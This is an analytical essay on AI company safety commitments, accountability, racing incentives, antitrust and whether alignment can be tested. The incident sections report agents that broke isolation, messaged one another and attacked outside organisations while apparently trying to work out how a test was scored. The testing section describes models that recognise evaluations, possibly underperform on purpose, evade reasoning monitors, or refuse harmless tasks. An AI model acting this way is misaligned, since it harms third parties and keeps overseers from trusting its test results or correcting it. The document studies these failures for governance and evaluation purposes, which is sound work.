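Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, which is also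 a likely one in a commercial race.

Anthropic's main reason for changing the rule is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

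Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the danger was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

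Some of the safeguards might have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, on a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the standard unattainable at present and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by this point, but found the political climate hostile to regulation. It decided against defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, because it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blames "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

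*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard such promises from any AI company as worthless. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' account of the findings, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), says the voluntary system seems to be eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

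Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, went further and accused the companies of planning to release even demonstrably unsafe systems. That overstates what Anthropic's new text allows, since the company must still explain why the benefits of a release justify the risks. But it is fair to object that the collective action problem was just as foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when competitors haven't made the same promise, so one that lapses whenever competitors fall short offers little protection in a race.

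Under its old policy, Anthropic developed better classifiers against weapons misuse to meet the third safety level. It activated that level in May 2025, but in the same month it narrowed the level's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has also been more open than its competitors about its failures and changes of mind. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none had created more than minimal risk. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

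By Bovens's definition, Anthropic gave an account of its decision, but not to anyone who could reject it. The company followed its own procedure for revising the policy, but the governments, customers and members of the public who might have relied on the promise had no say in the decision to end it.

### Break-ins during testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Companies have constant access to their models, but that access is much less useful if nobody is watching closely.

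OpenAI then accepted outside scrutiny. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood, a safety research group, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's and 44 days after the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

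Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems about three months or more after they occurred, though Anthropic may not have known about them for some of that time. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

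The companies imposed the most immediate consequences on themselves. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures used up research time and money, so they were not a public relations exercise.

Governments were slower to respond. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack may not have prompted it.

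METR could ask questions and publish a judgement, which covers much of what Bovens requires of a forum. It could not make OpenAI pause or compensate anyone. A company that refused METR access after a similar incident would perhaps have lost only some goodwill.

### Who can compel a company to act

OpenAI's board has the clearest formal power over releases. Under the company's framework, the board can reverse a leadership decision and order a different course. The leadership can also act without waiting for the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's ability to override the group. The institute's reviewers could not work out which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, nine scored 10% or less for having a board committee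 that oversees risk.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a release decision only after it is made. The Trust has been entitled to regular briefings since April 2026, but it can't veto an ordinary release. Its greater power is the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, which it could use to change the company's direction over time but which is poorly suited to stopping an imminent release.

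The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Formally, this power is stronger and faster than any the Trust has. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would often be checking their own decisions.

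Staff can't directly force a company to follow its rules, but they are often the only people who know that it has broken one. Anthropic promises to investigate their reports of violations, to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. If it confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, according to the Future of Life Institute, but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising that the company won't retaliate.

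Outside the company, the US executive branch has acted fastest. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. The department relied on export controls and cited national security, grounds that are separate from whether Anthropic had followed its own policy.

Courts can order a company to pay for harm regardless of what its safety framework contains. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death claims from plaintiffs who allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide. Such cases can lead to compensation and force a company to hand over internal documents, but they begin only after somebody has died. They are also poorly suited to the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, because no single victim may be able to prove what caused the damage.

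California's SB 53 comes closest to making a company answer in court for its own safety rules. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic handles its duties under this law in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not be a breach of the law. The fine is also small for a company that spends far more on training a single model. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by making its promises vaguer.

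## Why would companies need a common standard at all?

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem when it dropped its promise to pause. If Anthropic was right, better company policies will help only a little, because each company's best choice depends on what the others do. A simple game theory model shows how the problem arises and what a common standard could change.

### A game for two firms

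Suppose two firms are developing similar models. Each can either be careful, testing thoroughly and holding a model back when in doubt, or move fast. The table gives one firm's payoff, and the other firm faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative and stand for everything the managers value, including profit, reputation and avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
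| Firm is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Firm is fast | 11 | 4 |

If the rival is careful, the firm gets 11 by being fast and 10 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the firm gets 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. Being fast is better either way, so both firms choose it and get 4 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had been careful. They could promise each other to be careful, but a promise alone wouldn't change the payoffs.

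Now suppose an auditor catches a fast firm with probability d and imposes a penalty S, so a fast firm loses dS on average. Against a careful rival, a fast firm now gets 11 − dS and a careful firm gets 10, so two careful firms will stay careful if dS exceeds 1. Against a fast rival, a fast firm gets 4 − dS and a careful firm gets 2, so if dS exceeds 2, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

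When the expected penalty, dS, is between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on how much firms trust each other to be careful. If the auditor catches one fast firm in four and the penalty is 6, dS is 1.5. A firm then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. In general, that probability must exceed 2 − dS. Without an audit, dS is 0 and the probability would have to exceed 200%, so no amount of trust is enough.

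*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, compares firms' expected payoffs. It finds that firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual caution, lose little when a rival cheats, gain little from cheating themselves, and lose a lot when everyone cheats. An audit reduces the gain from cheating, which also gives firms more reason to trust each other. Drug companies, like AI companies, want to reach the market first, but regulation, liability and buyers already penalize them for carelessness.

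Real auditors also sometimes punish careful firms by mistake. If this happens with probability f, the deterrent shrinks from dS to (d − f)S. If an auditor is as likely to punish a careful firm as a fast one, the penalty deters nobody, however heavy it is.

### When a third firm stays outside

Now suppose there is a third firm that hasn't joined the scheme, so the auditor has no power over it. A careful firm gets 2 if any rival is fast, while a fast firm gets 11 if both rivals are careful and 4 otherwise.

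The outsider goes fast and gets 11, while the two careful members get 2 each. A member that also goes fast gets 4 − dS, or 2.5 when dS is 1.5, which is more than it gets by staying careful. So an audit strong enough to keep two firms careful fails once a third stays out. A stricter audit would keep the members careful, but each could get 4 by leaving, and members of a voluntary scheme are free to leave.

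The outsider has no reason to join if joining lowers its payoff from 11 to 10. But if it believed the members would otherwise race, its choice would be between 10 and 4. The members could therefore make their caution conditional on everyone else's, as Anthropic's current policy does in some situations. If the outsider doesn't believe them, though, everyone ends up racing.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to organise a halt after a model fails its tests. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or be required by law to run the tests and pause. Only a legal requirement can bind a firm that never agreed to take part, and only if the firm is within the law's jurisdiction.

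### Racing with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which caution is a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

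Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the maximum capability a team can have. If that figure is 1 or more, they all choose full safety.

When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show why trust, or fewer competitors, might matter as much as good intentions.

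In the model, the probability of disaster also rises from 50% to 67% if two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts precautions when it knows a rival is close behind. A standard that required companies to publish detailed capability scores could therefore intensify the race. Askell and colleagues recommend more openness, but mainly about how companies make decisions and whether they follow safety norms. Ideally, an audit would show whether a firm was careful without revealing how far ahead it was, but this is hard because tests for dangerous abilities measure capability.

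Neither model describes the industry very closely. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a finishing line, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a race that never ends, and that late entrants to a market often do better than the first. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round.

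### The industry's own case for acting together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

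The signatories describe a situation like the one in the game, with "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as the claim that no company or country can slow things down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents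 could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

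According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to set standards together while legislators work, because passing laws takes time. But he considers regulation more effective, since it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. The game with a third firm suggests the same. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself.

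The letter and the essay are good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, and those beliefs matter because a firm that expects its rivals to race has more reason to race itself. The two documents are weaker evidence that the actual payoffs match the table. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer and in September didn't depend on any agreement that its competitors would wait, so a company can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. The case for acting together is much stronger for a slowdown of a year or two, which is what Amodei wants.

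Governments may also decline to take part. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and China called it a "Cold War playbook".

### Outsiders, buyers and the public

The table covers only the firms. Faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian who never bought the car, and Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm. Courts can make a company pay only up to what it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. If both firms preferred racing, they would have no collective action problem, but the public would still be in danger. An industry agreement wouldn't help, because neither firm would want one.

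Buyers can't inspect a model's safety any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, so they won't pay extra for caution they can't see. Waiting for accidents to show which models are unsafe is a poor method when one accident might be catastrophic. A common test could let buyers compare models and reward careful firms, but it could also falsely reassure them if it measured the wrong thing.

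People may also want a say in rules that affect them, even if the rules work well without it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the current race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning and preparing to go public. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. Legitimacy is therefore an argument against each company writing its own rules, and equally against a few companies writing them together. A private agreement might be worse, because a customer who dislikes one company's rules could no longer switch to a competitor with different ones. A common standard would need people from outside the industry to help write it in order to be legitimate.

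### Fixing the wrong method

A standard written too early could force every company to make the same mistake. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that detailed, long-term prescriptions would be premature and that regulators who can't measure risk may be too strict or too lenient. The companies' experience since then supports this. Quick biology tests like Anthropic's have stopped being informative, but if a 2023 standard had made them compulsory, every developer might still be running them.

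This is a good reason not to write a particular test or pass mark into a standard that is hard to change. It is a weaker reason to reject a rule requiring outsiders to check any safety claims a company makes, since that rule can stay the same when the tests change.

Companies that try different approaches may also learn more than companies that all follow one. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread through competition. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

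Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the mechanism can only work for practices that recruits or customers can see. Trying rival approaches also reveals little unless companies publish results that others can compare, which is an argument for common test methods. Companies could still try something stricter under a common minimum, but probably not under a single compulsory method.

### Incumbents and antitrust law

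Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) argues that a slowdown would freeze competition and prop up a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only wealthy, established companies could meet the new requirements.

The game partly supports these critics, because each firm gains 6 when both agree to be careful, much as the members of a price-fixing cartel gain from their agreement. Askell and colleagues distinguish the two cases by their effect on everyone else. A price war hurts the firms but helps their customers, so antitrust law protects it, whereas a race to cut safety hurts the public as well. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, but it could still protect the leaders from a rival about to overtake them.

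In the United States, agreements between competitors fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act. If an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, courts condemn it without weighing its benefits, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore treats joint safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, as much less risky than a promise to slow down together. A common standard can fall between the two. For example, companies might agree not to release a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate until it passes further tests. This safety rule would also delay products.

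On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), and treats the essay as an offer that the other companies accepted. As evidence of intent, the plaintiffs cite a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he did not plan to wait for an antitrust exemption. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

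Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

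Other officials think companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The division's current head has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to limit the speed of development, but a much smaller one to sharing test methods or information about threats. Companies could also avoid much of the antitrust problem by letting legislators set the limit.

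### Each company for itself

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds that each company should answer for its own products. This would prevent anyone from using an industry agreement as an excuse when something goes wrong. It would also require no new institution, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

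In terms of the game, Zuckerberg's position works if courts, regulators and customers already make dS greater than 2. That is plausible for ordinary defects, where a victim can identify the product and the company can afford to pay. It is much less plausible for a cyberattack that nobody can trace to one model, or for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. To decide whether a company had been careless, courts would also need some idea of what a careful developer does. Without a common standard, they would have to work that out from the companies' differing practices, one case at a time.

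## Can alignment be written as a testable requirement?

A court, customer or regulator can use a common standard only if a company could fail to meet it and outsiders can check whether the company has met it. This is difficult even for dangerous abilities, but a single test in which a model breaks into a well-defended network shows that it can. Alignment is harder to test because it concerns what a model tends to do, and the evidence for it is mostly that the model didn't misbehave in the situations somebody thought to test.

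### Deciding what counts as a failure

People disagree about much of what an aligned system should do, and even rules that almost everyone accepts are hard to write precisely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that it is still hard to specify desired behaviour exactly enough for models to show it reliably across the range of real uses.

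A testable alignment standard would have to settle ambiguous cases before anyone ran the test, because otherwise the graders would be deciding part of the standard as they marked. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on rules such as "don't leak personal data", and it was unclear whether an agent that sent someone's details to a doctor without anonymising them had leaked anything. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, human graders failed it for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. An agent could also fail for being too cautious, by refusing a harmless task because a file contained a malicious instruction.

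### How many clean runs are enough?

Take the earlier rule that an AI agent must not switch off its logs, and suppose that an agent breaks it in a proportion p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs so many clean runs that an agent failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them. So 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives

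n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 runs without a single failure. If the tester allows one failure, the number rises to 4,742. The tester also has to fix the number in advance, because a company that could keep testing until the record looked good would eventually get a good record.

Stricter limits require proportionally more testing. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A limit of 1 in 1,000 isn't very strict for a widely used product, since an agent that failed at that rate and carried out a million tasks a day would fail about a thousand times a day. Long tasks also increase the computation needed. Some of the hacking tests that Seah and colleagues describe allowed an agent 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the 2,995 attempts needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 could use about 7.5 billion tokens.

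Most published tests are far smaller. Seah and colleagues gave each agent 156 tasks in each language and ran each task once. A perfect score would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.9%. An agent that failed an average of once in 1,000 runs would have had an 86% chance of a perfect score.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use. Running one prompt three thousand times would reveal little about other prompts. Some real users also try to make the model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update reports that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. A model's failure rate therefore depends on who uses it and how, so a standard would have to specify whose use the limit covers.

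### When a model recognises the test

Random sampling works for light bulbs because a bulb performs the same whether or not it is being tested. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only a tenth of the runs then provide any evidence, so the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough. Testers don't know what percentage the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

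Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, so a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is as well as safer. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one agent carried out a task that involved inventing an identity and using it to apply for a US social security number, while advising that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". The graders found at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. Unrealistic tools, which testers can improve, caused much of this, but in some cases the agents seemed to work it out from something else.

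Testers can also read a model's chain of thought. Seah and colleagues recommend recording it because it can expose an unsafe plan even when the outcome is harmless. But written reasoning does not fully record how a model reaches its answer. In the worst results from their exercise, an agent's reasoning, actions and final answer matched in only 84% of tasks. Those mismatches were probably just mistakes. OpenAI found that its Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when told to. This is more worrying because it suggests that the check becomes less reliable as models gain control over what they write. A standard that required innocent-looking reasoning could make this worse by giving companies a reason to train models to make their reasoning look innocent.

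### Turning company thresholds into common minimums

Dangerous abilities are easier to test, but companies still describe them in words that outsiders can't readily check. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to turn the differing thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into common minimums that any company could exceed. They compare the companies' wordings, look for shared meaning, and convert it into a quantity. They then specify how to measure it and what evidence an auditor would need.

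The result is clearest for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 was double the normal rate of progress, provided that AI had plausibly caused much of the increase. OpenAI's was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anterola and colleagues assume that Anthropic's doubling lasts a year and that OpenAI's "several months" means three. Either way, a company finishes one year ahead, since doubling its pace for a year yields two years' progress and going five times as fast for three months yields 15 months' progress. They adopt OpenAI's version as the common minimum, because triggering it takes a more capable model, and Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit it.

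To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's latest model scores C₂ at time t₂ and an earlier one scored C₁ at time t₁, its rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its earlier rate, r₀, over a gap of at least three months. The earlier rate comes from a fixed period, since otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and the company might never cross the threshold.

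They then apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a score of 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so Anthropic's score rose 16 points at a rate of 43.6 a year. An earlier 16-point rise, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 357 days, a rate of 16.4 a year. The newer rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, well below the threshold of 5, which Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross.

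An outsider can repeat this calculation in a few minutes, which makes it a much better test than the phrase "substantially accelerating". But the common minimum is the least demanding reading of the companies' rules. On this measure, Anthropic had already more than doubled its pace, although only for about four months, and we can't tell from the calculation whether AI was responsible. The scores were Anthropic's own, on benchmarks it chose. A company could also lower its apparent rate by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues suggest auditors may need to see models earlier.

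The risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons can both be measured as expected harm. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the same figure without AI, and adjust for who can use the model. In their illustrative estimate, public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

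The cyberattack trigger proposed by Anterola and colleagues doesn't depend on that estimate. It applies when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least some of the time, within a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to meet. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't protect against a lucky run, because a single success always puts that bound above zero, but one genuine success is still good evidence that a model has the ability.

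They found no usable minimum for biological weapons, because no single test covers the whole path from idea to attack, is still hard enough to distinguish between models, and has been validated by several organisations. In Anthropic's trials, people planning with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful, but the model may have detected the trial and given less help than it could, or the difference may be noise from a small sample. Anthropic has also admitted that its higher threshold for biological weapons, read literally, would already cover many models.

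Anterola and colleagues propose no minimum for misalignment itself. Their method needs a measurable quantity, and nobody yet has a good measure of a model's tendency to act against human direction.

### What governments learned by testing together

A common test is useful only if different testers get similar results from it. Governments have tried to achieve this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's name and mandate changed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom coordinates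 the work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The Network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which tested chatbots in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and institutes then graded the answers in languages their staff knew. On average, graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, although English did worse than other languages on privacy.

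The third exercise tested agents on fraud and data leaks, and they did much worse. One passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. Agents often failed even harmless tasks because they couldn't use the tools, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence of misalignment.

The published results compare languages, graders and settings more than they compare institutes. Because most institutes graded their own languages, it is hard to separate a difference between two institutes from a difference between two languages. But the exercises do reveal several reasons why two competent institutes could disagree about the same model:

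- **Local law and custom.** Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests that the test treated as malicious no longer were.
- **Human judgement.** Graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same actions were harmful. Some chose pass or fail in doubtful cases, while others more readily marked them "not applicable".
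- **AI graders.** In the agent tests, AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually more lenient, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin. At the lowest of those rates, a person and an AI grader would disagree on about 450 of the 2,995 runs in the sampling example.
- **Test settings.** The UK, EU and Australian institutes ran hacking tests on two further models. One model did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success.

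Chance also affects test scores. On the easier hacking benchmark, about half the tasks went well in some of an agent's ten attempts and badly in others, so an institute that ran each task once could easily have got a different score.

A shared exercise also doesn't give every member an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part in the language tests as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya graded and analyzed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. In the third exercise Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own, a modest improvement. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although its institute built the version of one hacking benchmark that the others used. NIST (2026) says the US institute will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

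China is not a member, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. The report assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

In July 2026 the Network completed its first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check AI graders against people on a sample of answers, and record every change to the test. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easiest to score. The advice is sensible but mostly concerns tests of ability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of how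 likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which an alignment standard would need most. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Scores, procedures and safety cases

A standard could set a test, prescribe how a company must work, or require a safety case. The table gives an example of each for the rule about logs.

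| Form | What the standard could require | What a pass would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | No failures in 29,956 runs of a shared test | The failure rate on that test is probably below 1 in 10,000 |
| Prescribed process | An outside evaluator tests each new version before release | The company had the work done |
| Safety case | An argument that the agent can't reach the logs, and that staff would notice at once if they stopped | Reviewers found the argument and evidence convincing |

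Test scores can already support thresholds for some dangerous abilities, such as the simulated network attack, and limits on common, well-defined failures, such as answering a known type of forbidden request. For alignment more broadly, a bad score is much more informative than a good one. An agent that switches off its logs in 50 of 1,000 realistic runs has a problem, whatever it does elsewhere, but an agent that never does so may have recognised the test. A standard could therefore treat a bad score as a reason to stop a release, but a good score shouldn't be enough to approve one.

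A process requirement is the easiest of the three to apply now. It could require companies to set the number of test runs in advance, publish the failures along with the total number of runs, have people check a sample of the AI grading, and look for signs that the model recognised the test. Companies can do this before anyone agrees on a full definition of alignment. But like the ISO management standards, such a requirement covers only procedures, so the process has to lead to a decision that somebody outside the company can examine.

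A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. A company might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would contain the model even if it tried, or that the model has no tendency to try. The first argument still works for many ordinary models, but Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out that its models have reached its research threshold shows that the argument is getting harder to make for the most advanced ones. The third argument is the weakest today because it depends on tests that a model might recognise.

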